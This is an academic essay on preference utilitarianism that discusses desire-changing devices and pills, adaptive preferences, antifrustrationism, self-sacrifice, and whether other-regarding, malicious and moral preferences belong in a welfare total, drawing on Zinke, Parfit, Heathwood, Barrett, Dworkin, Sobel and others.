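If a patron benefits Paul by sending him to business school, it is by changing what Paul wants. Desires also change on their own, but when people can change them deliberately, a preference utilitarian has to count doing so as another way to raise welfare. Suppose a girl has a banana but wants an apple, with a strength of 5. Her parents can fetch her an apple or get her to want the banana just as strongly instead. Either way, she ends up with a satisfied desire of strength 5, so the total that the principle of utility maximises is the same.

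A desire can be satisfied by changing the world to match it or by changing the desire to match the world. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes these as two directions of fit. Preference utilitarians usually think only of changing the world. If a man is starving, they would give him food, not persuade him to want to die. But their principle requires only that there be as much satisfaction as possible, so it also allows changing the desire.

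### When changing a desire seems right

Zinke doesn't think utilitarians should simply rule out changing desires. She imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents can't satisfy this desire, so it seems right for them to encourage an interest in painting or sport, or perhaps to introduce her to punk music. Zinke also describes a couple planning their honeymoon. One wants to go to the sea and the other to the mountains, but they can't afford both and want to go together. The only way to satisfy them both is to change what at least one of them wants.

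These examples are persuasive, but the changes may be right for reasons other than the satisfaction they bring. The couple want to go away together and would presumably like to agree, so a friend who persuades one of them to change their mind serves a desire they already have. The teenager's parents use gentle methods, which leave her free to go on singing. Fewer people would approve if her parents gave her a pill that made her long to be an accountant, even if the pill were more likely to work.

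### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke takes the same reasoning to its limit with a preference adjustment machine, which first deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires, then gives her the strongest possible desires for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she will badly want it to be even. Preference utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone ought to plug into the machine and plug everyone else in too. Zinke finds this hard to accept, and no easier if the machine can only change the content of existing desires, not create new ones.

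*The Desire Machine* describes a similar device and compares it with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a simulation of any experience they want. Desire theorists can say that people in the experience machine, like anyone who is happily deceived, lack the real things they want. This explanation doesn't apply to someone who has been through the desire machine, because she lives in the real world, knows what is going on, and has everything she wants. She also has no reason to get up in the morning, since she never wants anything to be different.

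An obvious objection is that most people do not want anyone tampering with their desires. The would-be pop star may want to keep wanting to be a pop star. This is a second-order desire, a desire about her other desires, and changing her ambition would frustrate it. Zinke replies that one should change the second-order desire first. If she has a third-order desire to keep the second-order one, that must be changed before it, and so on. If the series has no end, the machine can change all of them at once. In each case, changing her ambition frustrates no desire she still has.

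Zinke notices a gap in this reply. Someone might want nobody to interfere with any of her desires, including this one. The machine would frustrate that desire whatever order it changed her desires in, and such a desire is probably closer to what people actually want than a neat hierarchy. But it is only one desire, and if it has a strength of 100 and the machine creates satisfied desires with a total strength of 10,000, the gain far outweighs the loss. And on Heathwood's rule that a desire counts only if the person has it when its object obtains, there is no loss, because she no longer has this desire once the machine has finished.

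Zinke therefore considers a rule that would allow the honeymoon and forbid the machine: satisfy people's existing desires, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If only satisfaction matters, a desire is no more important for having existed first. The natural reasons for favouring existing desires are that people should decide for themselves what they want, or that their desires are part of who they are, and both appeal to values other than satisfaction. Her doubt seems well founded. The rule would also need to say what counts as impossible, since giving people what they want is often possible but takes far more resources than changing their minds.

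A utilitarian could still oppose the machine on practical grounds. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, agrees that overriding people's consent tends to damage trust and lead to worse outcomes. But someone who relies only on such reasons must still accept that the machine would be better for a person who refuses it. St. Jules thinks it would be worse for that person, because it is worse by the standards of everything they care about. This disagreement is about what welfare is, so a practical rule about consent can't settle it.

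### Drugs, pills and easy desires

In the best-known case of this kind, Derek Parfit imagines offering to make someone's life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which she can satisfy at once because he will give her ample supplies. Over twenty years, she will satisfy about 7,300 strong desires. The counting view implies that this is an enormous benefit, but hardly anybody would regard it as a benefit at all.

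The ranking view does better at first. It implies that life with the drug is not better for her if she would rather live without it. But a stronger drug could also make her prefer being addicted. A defender of the view would then have to count only the preferences she had before the first injection and ignore all her later ones.

John Rawls had already made the general complaint in 1982, in the collection that Sen and Williams edited. He wrote that if satisfaction is what matters, people must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and to give up attachments and loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. He called such people "bare persons".

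Richard Arneson argued similarly that the desire theory implies people should form whatever desires are easiest to satisfy. In the example St. Jules quotes, Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He is then offered a pill that will replace all his desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The pill guarantees him more satisfaction over his life, so on the counting view he should take it.

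People may resist this example partly because they look down on television. To avoid this, St. Jules supposes instead that the pill makes Arneson want only to learn about the world. He will leave Sam, live modestly on his savings and read science happily for the rest of his life. Many people admire a life of study, yet the pill still seems a bad choice for a man who loves his family and does not want to stop. It must be objectionable mainly because he would lose what he already cares about.

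A person can also acquire easily satisfied desires without a pill. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) describes Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms an intrinsic desire to live past 70. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60, 55 and so on. Each is satisfied as soon as she has it, so the counting view implies that her welfare rises each time. Hemmerich asks readers to set aside any gratitude or pleasure she might feel, since those could be good for her in other ways. Without them, it is hard to see what she has gained. Wanting a long life is sensible, unlike wanting the drug, so a theorist cannot solve the problem by excluding foolish desires.

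Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, thought that Rawls had misread the theory. On Barry's reading, it is good to satisfy the wants a person actually has, but there is nothing good about giving someone extra wants along with their objects. He mentions a film in which a struggling songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, while another man takes over his old life and lives with his wife. The songwriter complains that this was not the bargain, and Barry agrees, because the songwriter wanted everything to stay the same except that his songs would be hits.

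Barry's reading fits the idea that a person's good has to suit the person she already is. But *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) gives several reasons for thinking that new satisfied desires can be good for people. It seems kind to introduce a friend to a dish or a hobby that she will come to love. A person who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. And a newborn baby's death seems a very great loss, though the baby had no desires about the years ahead. A utilitarian who ignored all new desires would have trouble explaining these judgments, while one who counted them all would again face the problem raised by the drug example.

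### Sour grapes

Machines and pills of this kind are imaginary, but people often do lose interest in what they cannot have. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust in this way to the available options. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, asks why satisfying wants should be the standard of justice when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. For a utilitarian, the fox loses no welfare by being kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't get them. Similarly, a woman whose family never let her study may stop wanting to, and a government that went only by her present wishes would see no reason to offer her a place at university.

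In *Sour Grapes*, Elster makes two complaints about utilitarianism. If preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever a government did, so the principle of utility would give it no guidance. Even where the principle does give guidance, satisfying a preference formed by adaptation does not seem to be the right aim. The fox in the fable differs from a Buddhist who works at wanting less, because a causal process unknown to the fox has changed its desire.

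The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks critics have been too quick to condemn adaptive preferences. People come to like the food they grew up with and choose careers from those open to them, and these preferences are usually rational. He proposes that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if the person who has it endorses it on reflection. He admits that this test needs work. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but requiring them to know everything about every alternative would be too demanding.

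Bruckner's test gives a sensible result for a man who could not become a pilot, trained as a carpenter, and now thinks carpentry suits him better. It is less reliable for the woman who never studied, because the upbringing that removed her desire may also have shaped how she reflects on it. It would fail if a version of Zinke's machine installed the endorsement along with the desire. To avoid this, the test would have to consider how the endorsement came about, and Zinke doubts that a pure preference utilitarian can explain why a desire's origin should matter if the desire is satisfied.

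### Counting only frustration

Christoph Fehige's reply changes the arithmetic. In an essay in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), he argues that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire at all, while a frustrated desire is worse than none. He calls this view antifrustrationism. Peter Singer compared it to keeping a ledger in which each new desire enters a debt. Satisfying the desire pays off the debt, but never leaves the person in credit. If *S* is the total strength of a person's satisfied desires and *F* is the total strength of her frustrated ones, the two ways of measuring her welfare are

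counting view: *W* = *S* − *F*

antifrustrationism: *W* = −*F*.

Fehige asks whether we would do a woman called Kate a favour if we painted the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gave her a pill that made her want it to be red. Suppose that this desire and any others we might change have a strength of 5. Her welfare then changes as follows:

| What we do for Kate | Counting view | Antifrustrationism |
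|---|---|---|
| Create a desire and satisfy it | +5 | 0 |
| Create a desire that stays frustrated | −5 | −5 |
| Satisfy a frustrated desire she already has | +10 | +5 |
| Remove a frustrated desire | +5 | +5 |
| Remove a satisfied desire | −5 | 0 |

The top row gives the answer most people want about the red tree. It also handles Gertrude's birthday wishes and Parfit's drug, since the injections only satisfy desires that the drug created. Antifrustrationism still explains why the addict should get her injection once she has the craving, because leaving it unsatisfied would then be bad for her.

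But on the antifrustrationist view, people still have a reason to use the preference adjustment machine to delete their frustrated desires, though not to add satisfied ones. Take someone with satisfied desires of total strength 60 and frustrated desires of total strength 40. On the counting view, her welfare is 20. It rises to 60 when the machine deletes her frustrated desires, and to 1,060 if the machine then adds satisfied desires worth 1,000. On the antifrustrationist view, her welfare starts at −40, rises to 0 after the deletions, and stays there when the new desires are added.

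Hemmerich makes the same point with the case of Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She can escape through a tunnel, which will probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Say the desire has a strength of 50 and the tunnel works nine times out of ten. For an antifrustrationist, the pill is worth 50 and the tunnel only 45, so she should take the pill and stay in her cell. Hemmerich treats this result as a reason to reject antifrustrationism. On the counting view, the pill is still worth 50, but the tunnel is worth 90, because escaping would turn a frustrated desire into a satisfied one. But the counting view would also favor the pill if it made Beth want to stay in prison with a strength of 50, because the pill would then be worth 100.

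Antifrustrationism, in this simple form, does not answer Rawls either. Suppose Arneson's life without the pill has satisfied desires worth 90 and frustrated ones worth 10, and that after taking it he has satisfied desires worth 200 and no frustrated ones. On the counting view, taking the pill is better by 200 to 80. It is also better on antifrustrationism, by 0 to −10, because even a happy marriage involves some disappointments and the pill removes them.

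The result changes if a desire can still count after the person has lost it. Arneson wanted to grow old with Sam, and if he takes the pill he will not. If that lost desire has a strength of 50, his score with the pill is −50 for an antifrustrationist, which is worse than −10, and no number of pleasant evenings with a book can offset it. On the counting view his score is still 150, which is above 80. Beth's lost desire for freedom would count against her pill in the same way. This is the most attractive form of antifrustrationism, because it prevents new desires from outweighing people's attachments. But it brings back the problem with past desires and makes it worse. Anyone who wanted to be an astronaut at eight and became a contented accountant would carry that frustration for life, and no satisfied desire could offset it.

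Antifrustrationism also implies that no life is better than never having been born. A life in which every desire is satisfied scores 0, the same as not existing. If a person has satisfied desires worth 1,000 and one frustrated desire worth 1, she scores −1, so it would have been better for her not to exist. Fehige accepts this. Hemmerich adds the case of Anna, who is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day. Because she does so, she has the highest possible score. The counting view at least implies that she could be much better off if she came to care about other things and got them.

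Singer suggested adding a constant to everyone's score, so that a life with modest frustration still counts as worth living. With a constant of 10, a life whose frustrations subtract 8 scores 2. Hemmerich reports that Singer conceded this looks ad hoc. The constant also doesn't change any comparison within a life, so Beth should still take the pill and Anna is still as well off as anyone can be.

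Frustration may also be the wrong thing to count. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood gives a new argument that people are harmed by getting something they are averse to, not by failing to get something they want. On that view, a man who would love a yacht and never owns one misses a benefit but suffers no harm. An antifrustrationist who agreed could subtract value only when people get what they are averse to, but would still have nothing to add for the good things in a life.

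### Other ways to protect existing desires

Another approach is to count satisfied desires as good but exclude some, such as those produced by hypnosis. Dietz imagines a hypnotist who makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, once she wants the book it seems good for her to get it, and excluding the desire would imply that it isn't. The exclusion also wouldn't stop people from raising their scores by adding satisfied desires with respectable origins.

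St. Jules favours what he calls preference-affecting views, which support satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. One version counts only the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Dietz develops a version in which the preferences that count depend on who is judging. The woman's desire for the book does not count for the hypnotist while he can still choose whether to give her that desire. It does count for a friend who knows the hypnosis will happen and can order the book in advance, and for the hypnotist once he has finished.

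Dietz thinks this gives the right advice to the hypnotist and the friend but has serious drawbacks. A woman's welfare would depend on who was asking and when, so it would no longer be a fact about her life. The woman, who has no control over the hypnosis, would have to regard it as a benefit, while the hypnotist would not. A utilitarian would also have to decide whose measure of her welfare to include in the total. This matters most for those with the most power to shape what others want, such as parents, governments and developers of AI systems that alter their users' preferences.

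Dale Dorsey instead bases the protection on reasons for action. He grants that new satisfied desires raise a person's welfare, but holds that she has reason to pursue only what she would want independently of the choice she is making. An athlete with Olympic ambitions and mixed prospects therefore has no reason to take a pill that would make him content with competent shuffleboard. Dorsey says that taking it would be a terrible tragedy. Dietz replies that anyone who finds it tragic presumably thinks the athlete would be worse off, which Dorsey's account of welfare denies. Dietz allows that the athlete may have other reasons to stay true to himself, but a large enough gain in welfare from the pill could outweigh them.

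*The Desire Machine* considers requiring new desires to cohere with old ones. This would count against entering the machine, but an adult's desires don't cohere well with those she had at five, and someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The paper instead proposes that a satisfied desire adds more to welfare the more fitting it is, meaning the more desirable its object is for that person. The machine would make people want every injustice that actually occurs, and satisfying such desires would add little or nothing to their welfare. This explains why entering the machine is bad for them without penalising ordinary changes of taste. But somebody would have to judge how desirable mountain biking is for Arneson before working out what he would lose by taking the pill, and Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy was supposed to leave that judgement to Arneson.

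## Desires about other people and about morality

Much of what Arneson would lose by taking the pill is not about him. He wants his family and friends to do well, presumably for their sake as much as his own. Most people have such desires, and many also care about strangers, forests, their country or doing what is right. If a person's good consists in getting whatever she desires, all these things are part of her own good, and it is hard to explain how anyone could sacrifice her own good for something else.

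### The father and his four sons

The philosopher Mark Overvold turned this worry into an argument in 1980. He imagines a man who wants more than anything for his four sons to attend an expensive private college. He is not rich, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes his death look like an accident. His sons go to college and lead very happy lives.

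Heathwood fills in what would have happened otherwise. The sons would have had decent but less rewarding lives. Their father would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and gone on to a long and satisfying life. He knows all this, keeps it vividly in mind, and still prefers to die. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost, and could have done something better for himself.
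2. If a person does something voluntarily, it is what he most wants to do, all things considered.
3. According to the desire theory, what a fully informed person most wants to do is best for him.
4. So a voluntary and informed act can never be worse for the person than an alternative, and self-sacrifice is impossible.
5. But self-sacrifice is possible, as the father's death shows. So the desire theory is false.

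If the argument works, the theory is wrong not just about the father but about every soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. In Thomas Schwartz's less dramatic example, he and his daughter both badly need medical treatment, and he can pay for only one of them to have it. He prefers that she be treated, and the theory seems to imply that her treatment is better for him than his own would be. In *Two Concepts of Utility*, Brandt accepted Overvold's argument and concluded that some of a person's desires must have no bearing on his welfare, though he did not try to say exactly which.

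Heathwood replies that step 3 holds only on the ranking view. On the counting view, the father's preference for the shorter life does not settle which life is better for him. Suppose his satisfied desires, including the one about college, outweigh his frustrated ones by 60 if he dies, and that his satisfied desires outweigh his frustrated ones by 400 if he lives. The longer life is then better for him by 340. He knows this and gives it up anyway, so the theory allows for self-sacrifice without excluding any of his desires.

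Someone might object that a person who really understood these totals would prefer the longer life. Heathwood answers with an example in which an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. She can enjoy a decadent life while everyone else is miserable, or toil against her wishes while everyone else flourishes. Whichever she chooses, she will not care how other people are doing. She can understand that the decadent life would satisfy her desires far better and still choose to toil.

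A sacrifice is harder to identify when the person gives up nothing in the future. Alice badly wants to go dancing at a disco on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. Since she stays all evening, she presumably wants to be there more than she wants to be dancing. Heathwood points out that she may still satisfy her desires less well there than she would have at the disco, because on the counting view, the value of a night at the disco depends on the desires she would have had at the disco. For example, at the soup kitchen she might want to be there with a strength of 8 and want to be dancing with a strength of 6, for a balance of 2. At the disco, her desire to be dancing might have risen to 12 and her desire to be at the soup kitchen might have faded to 3, for a balance of 9. She would then give up 7 by volunteering. If she would instead have spent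 the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood thinks it is no longer obvious that she has sacrificed anything.

This shows that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice, but it probably doesn't allow for enough of it. The father's death is a great sacrifice on the counting view partly because he would have got over his disappointment. A more constant father might have enjoyed his long life just as much but never stopped wanting, very strongly, for his sons to have gone to college. Since a desire's frustration is not a feeling, this desire could go unsatisfied for forty years without making him unhappy. If it were strong enough, the counting view would imply that dying was better for him. On this view, a father sacrifices less the more steadily he cares about his sons, which is odd.

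### Desires that involve oneself

Overvold's own remedy, in a chapter of the same volume as Brandt's essay, was to count only desires that involve the person who has them. On his proposal, a desire counts only if what is desired could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. A man's desires to be free of pain and to know Greek count, because neither is possible unless he exists. His desire that his sons attend college does not count, because they could attend after his death. Overvold still allows that an unselfish act can be the best thing for the person who does it, for example because helping others gives him great satisfaction.

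But the result of this test depends on how we word the desire. If a man wants his *present wife* to be happy, he has to be alive for his desire to be satisfied, because otherwise she would be his widow. Overvold therefore adds that the man must want the thing because of his own part in it. To check this, we imagine him without any of the desires that fail the test and ask whether he would still want his present wife to be happy. He might, if he cared about being the one who made her happy.

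Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, objects that the test still counts some of the wrong desires. A person's desire to keep her promises, or never to kill, essentially involves herself, so it passes the test. Yet keeping a promise at great personal cost is a standard example of putting duty before one's own interests. The test may also exclude too much, such as a man's wish that somebody manage his estate well after his death. Heathwood's objection is simpler. If what someone wants most tonight is for her team to win, and it wins, he does not see how a desire theorist can deny that something went well for her.

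### Wanting something for one's own sake

Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. If every satisfied desire counts, the cure makes Parfit's life go better. Heathwood's rule that a desire counts only while the person has it would avoid this result, because Parfit has forgotten. But Barrett (2025) points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that the recovery hardly seems to benefit Parfit even if he remembers the stranger, still wants the cure and hears about it when it happens.

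Barrett thinks that philosophers have overlooked part of what a desire is. They usually describe it with three terms, which are the person *A* who has the desire, the state of affairs *x* that *A* wants, and the strength *s*. Barrett adds the target *t*, the person for whose sake *A* wants it:

D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*).

A woman who is up for an award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake rather than hers. He wants the same thing either way, and may want it just as strongly, so the difference must lie in the target of his desire. Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it for her own sake, that is, when the target *t* is the person *A* herself.

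This proposal gives sensible answers in the cases so far. Parfit wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, and the father wants his sons to go to college for their sake, so neither desire counts toward his own welfare. It also explains why a child's good fortune often does benefit a parent. A mother who tells her son to wear a helmet "for me" wants him to be safe partly for her own sake.

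An obvious objection is that the proposal is circular. If wanting something for someone's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them, the theory explains a person's good in terms of itself. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for them. A parent might tell her rich, contented and villainous son that she wants him to become a decent person for his sake, even if it makes him worse off. Barrett treats the target of a desire as a basic psychological fact, as many philosophers treat its strength.

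Someone could also want, for his own sake, that a passing stranger be cured, without feeling any connection to the stranger that would explain the desire. Barrett is unsure about this case but compares it to wanting to have exactly 92 friends. Such pointless desires are a problem for any desire theory, and the restriction on whose sake a desire is for was not meant to solve it.

Barrett's restriction is the most promising of these, because whether a woman wants something for her own sake is a fact about her, not a judgement about what she should want. But the restriction makes welfare harder to measure. A mother who pays for her daughter's treatment wants it mostly for her daughter's sake and partly for her own, and only the second part counts toward the mother's welfare. She might pay the same amount whatever the proportions were, so her choice doesn't show how much of her preference is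 for her own sake.

Even an agreed account of welfare would not settle what people owe each other. T. M. Scanlon's example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If the man wants the monument for the god's sake, Barrett's theory does not count it as part of his welfare. But if he wants it for his own sake, and wants it more than food, a preference utilitarian who could give him either would have to give him the monument. Scanlon denies that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as his claim to help in getting enough to eat, however much he prefers the monument.

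### Counting one benefit more than once

Suppose that a town has one benefit to give away, which would be worth 10 to Ann or 12 to Ben. On these figures Ben should have it. But Ann has two friends, each of whom wants Ann to have what is good for her with a strength of 3, and nobody takes any such interest in Ben. If every satisfied desire counts, the totals are

Ann: 10 + 3 + 3 = 16

Ben: 12.

Ann gets the benefit because she has friends. By the same reasoning, a hospital with one dose of a medicine would have more reason to give it to a popular patient than to a lonely one who needed it slightly more.

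Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of result. Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would ignore all external preferences, including friendly ones. Including them would be "a form of double counting", he argued, because Ann's prospects would then depend on how much other people liked her as well as on what she and Ben stood to gain.

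H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out would be undercounting, since it would deny equal concern to the people who have them. Hart is right about the arithmetic, because the total for Ann counts three people's desires once each. Her benefit seems to be counted three times only if one already thinks that her friends gain nothing when they get what they want for her. Chang makes much the same point, and Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. Whether anything has been counted twice therefore depends on which desires belong to a person's welfare. If Barrett is right, and the friends want this purely for Ann's sake, their desires should not be in a total of welfare at all.

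The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the problem should lead utilitarians back to counting happiness instead of satisfied desires. He distinguishes being made happy by another person's good fortune from merely caring about it. If seeing Ann do well would give each of her friends happiness worth 1, that happiness is a further benefit, and adding it brings her total to 12, equal to Ben's. But if her friends merely want her to do well, adding the strength of that desire counts her benefit again.

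Ng directs this argument at Harsanyi, who relies on informed preferences because ignorance distorts actual ones. Ng replies that informed preferences can also be poor guides to welfare, because they include pure concern for others and because people are born with tendencies to undervalue the future or to favour the survival of their genes over their own welfare. Ng thinks that if Harsanyi corrects for ignorance, he should correct for these too, and that what remains is happiness.

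Ng has a good case for removing pure concern from the total, but the total would still include more than happiness. The desire for real love over a convincing pretence, which Harsanyi had used against the happiness theory, would remain. That desire isn't obviously irrational, and people may have it for their own sake, so Ng's point about double counting does not apply to it.

Counting people's concern for others can also harm the people who have it. Sobel takes an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which Desdemona and Iago have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if it would otherwise go to waste, but she wants only half because she thinks an equal division would be fair. Splitting the difference between what they want gives Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter.

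If Desdemona believes that it is right to satisfy preferences in this way, she will now want only the quarter that the procedure gives her. Splitting the difference again gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on until she has almost nothing. Iago gains at every step because he cares only about himself.

### Malicious desires

Friendly desires at least do nobody direct harm. Bernard Williams imagines a severely prejudiced majority who find it unpleasant even to know that a small minority lives among them. If their discomfort and dislike count, a utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority.

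R. M. Hare answered that such cases are far-fetched. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around should be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh the suffering that satisfying it would cause, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He argued that ordinary moral convictions are for ordinary situations and may go wrong in bizarre ones.

Chang replies that the desires need not be intense if enough people have them. Suppose driving out one family would harm its members by a total of 10,000 units, and each of their neighbours wants them gone with a strength of only 1 unit. Then 10,001 neighbours are enough to justify driving the family out. Giving prejudice a tenth of its normal weight just raises the number to 100,001, so a theorist who wants to rule out this result has to exclude the prejudice altogether. Chang adds that more ordinary cases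 are easy to find. When officials are undecided about an immigration rule, counting xenophobia as a reason for the stricter version could lead them to choose it.

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social total. He thought that people's obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. He still included the extra concern that people have for their families and friends, so he would have counted the desires of Ann's friends. Sobel reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had followed Dworkin in excluding all external preferences, kind or malicious.

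Critics object that every such exclusion relies on a standard other than preference. The objection is weakest against Barrett, whose restriction rests on a claim about what welfare is. But that restriction does not exclude malice, since a sadist may well, for his own sake, want his victim to suffer, and may still want it when fully informed. According to Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, the sadist then benefits from getting what he wants. Harsanyi can leave this benefit out of the total only by saying that some welfare does not matter.

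That position is coherent, but it abandons welfarism, the claim within the principle of utility that only welfare makes a state of affairs better or worse. Chang retells an example from Amartya Sen. In one society, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, which the poor person enjoys. Each of them has exactly the same level of welfare in both societies, so a welfarist has to rate the two as equally good. Someone who prefers the first is relying on a view about cruelty or fairness that can't be derived from any measure of satisfaction. Dworkin relies on a right to equal concern and respect, and Harsanyi on goodwill, so the charge seems correct as applied to both. That gives them a reason to defend these standards openly, but little reason to start counting sadistic preferences.

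### Welfare or everything a person cares about

Sobel thinks the disputes about scope leave preference utilitarians with a dilemma. If whatever a person prefers, all things considered, is better for her, then she cannot care about anything beyond the extent to which it benefits her. A utilitarian who asks her to put the general good above her own is then asking for something impossible, because once she prefers the general good, it becomes what is best for her. If her welfare instead includes only some of what she cares about, it is unclear why morality should give weight to her welfare and not to the other things she cares about. For example, she might rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than get an important boost to her career, and a utilitarian who counts only the career ignores what she considers more important.

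Heathwood's version of the theory avoids the first half of this dilemma, because the counting view includes all her desires and still allows that she can choose what is worse for her. But it leaves Sobel's underlying question open. The dying father's longer life contains the better balance of satisfaction, but he prefers the shorter one. Someone who wants to take him into account morally has to decide whether to give weight to that balance or to his preference.

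Sobel compares a utilitarian who weighs only welfare to a cheeky waiter. A customer orders a salad, and the waiter asks what she would want if health were no concern. She says ice cream, so he brings her that and says he is only respecting her wishes. Sobel's alternative, which he calls the autonomy principle, lets each person decide where to put the weight that morality gives her, provided she understands how it will be combined with everybody else's.

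The proviso matters because people can mean different things when they state a preference. Someone who says "I'd like us to see this film" may mean that the group ought to see it, all things considered, or may be casting one vote among several. Desdemona reported how she would divide the cake if it were up to her. If she had known that somebody would split the difference, she could honestly have said that she would like the whole cake and relied on the procedure to make the division fair by giving her half.

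The autonomy principle also suggests a better way to treat Ann's friends than ignoring them. If each of them has a fixed amount of weight, a friend who puts 3 units behind Ann has 3 fewer for her own concerns. Ann still benefits from her popularity, but her friends give something up, much as they would if they gave her money. This assumes that everyone's weight is on a common scale. Sobel says utilitarians could adapt whatever method they use to compare people's welfare.

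Sen raises an objection that Sobel admits is powerful. Some idealists would put all their weight behind a cause and none behind themselves, but it would still be wrong for other people to neglect or hurt them, even if doing so did not harm the cause. Sobel suggests that a person's basic needs should always count, whatever she says, and that she should control the rest. This would also protect the man with the monument, whose hunger would have a claim on others even if he preferred that they send stone for the monument.

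This position is attractive for someone deciding how to respond to another person's wishes, but it replaces the quantity that the principle of utility was supposed to maximise. If a woman assigns most of her weight to the rainforest's survival, and it survives, that adds a great deal to the total even if her own life is going badly. Sobel accepts that some people will not want to call the result consequentialism. It no longer adds up people's welfare, so it isn't preference utilitarianism.

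### Desires that oppose the principle of utility

Some people have moral desires that conflict with the principle of utility. Dworkin's example is a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everybody's preferences count equally, so they have to regard the Nazi's view as false. Dworkin argues that they would contradict themselves if they gave weight to the Nazi's wish to see it put into practice.

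Chang thinks "contradiction" is too strong a word. A utilitarian can consider a political theory false, try to argue people out of it, and still believe she ought to count their desire to live under it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) includes a similar reply. If the Nazi's preference prevailed in a utilitarian calculation, the justification for its success would be utilitarian, which would undermine his claim that his theory is the true one.

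A made-up example makes it easier to see what is wrong, if anything is. Policy U satisfies 1,000 units of people's desires about their own lives, and policy R satisfies 900. But 100 people believe that R is morally right, and each wants it on those grounds with a strength of 2. The totals are

U: 1,000

R: 900 + (100 × 2) = 1,100.

The principle of utility therefore recommends R. The calculation is consistent, and a utilitarian who counts every desire should accept the result, though she may not be happy with it. People lose 100 units of what they wanted for themselves to satisfy desires based on others' belief in a theory that she thinks is mistaken and that they might give up after more thought. Chang says that such a utilitarian becomes partly "a political pollster", who asks what other people think is right instead of working it out.

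Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences would restore U, but it would also disregard the moral convictions of everyone who isn't a utilitarian, including egalitarians such as Rawls, whose views have little in common with the Nazi's. Barrett's restriction would restore U for a less contentious reason. People who want R because it is right usually don't want it for their own sake, so they are no better off when they get it.

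Now suppose that the 100 people have no view about U and R but want nobody to choose between them by adding up satisfaction. If an official does so anyway, she frustrates this desire whichever policy she picks. The desire therefore cannot affect her choice, and U still satisfies more desire than R, by 1,000 units to 900. The desire makes a difference only if she compares ways of choosing as well as policies. Tossing a coin would satisfy an average of 950 units of the other desires, plus the 200 units of desire that nobody choose by adding up satisfaction. The total is 1,150, so by the principle of utility, she should toss the coin.

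If the official does this calculation and then tosses a coin, the 100 people can still fairly complain that she settled the matter by adding up satisfaction. To satisfy them, the town would need officials who toss coins without first calculating that they should. This does not contradict the principle of utility either, because the principle is a standard for judging what people do, and adding up satisfaction is one way of deciding what to do. People may do better by that standard if they decide in some other way, just as people are often happier when they are not trying to be happy.

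A genuine contradiction requires a desire about the total itself. Suppose that the 100 people want the town not to choose whichever policy would satisfy desires more, and that this desire counts toward the total. Then no set of totals is consistent. If U would satisfy desires more, choosing R would give them what they want, so R would score 1,100 and beat U. If R would satisfy desires more, choosing R would frustrate them, so R would score only 900, while U would score 1,200. A tie is also impossible, because either choice would then satisfy them and U would lead by 1,200 to 1,100.

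The paradox disappears if the desire is weak. If its combined strength is 50 instead of 200, U can score 1,000 and R 950 without inconsistency. The paradox also disappears if the theory excludes the desire, as Barrett's would if the 100 people held it on principle. But someone could have the desire for his own sake, because he enjoyed annoying utilitarians, and if it were strong enough, the total would again be undefined.

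## Adding up satisfaction across people

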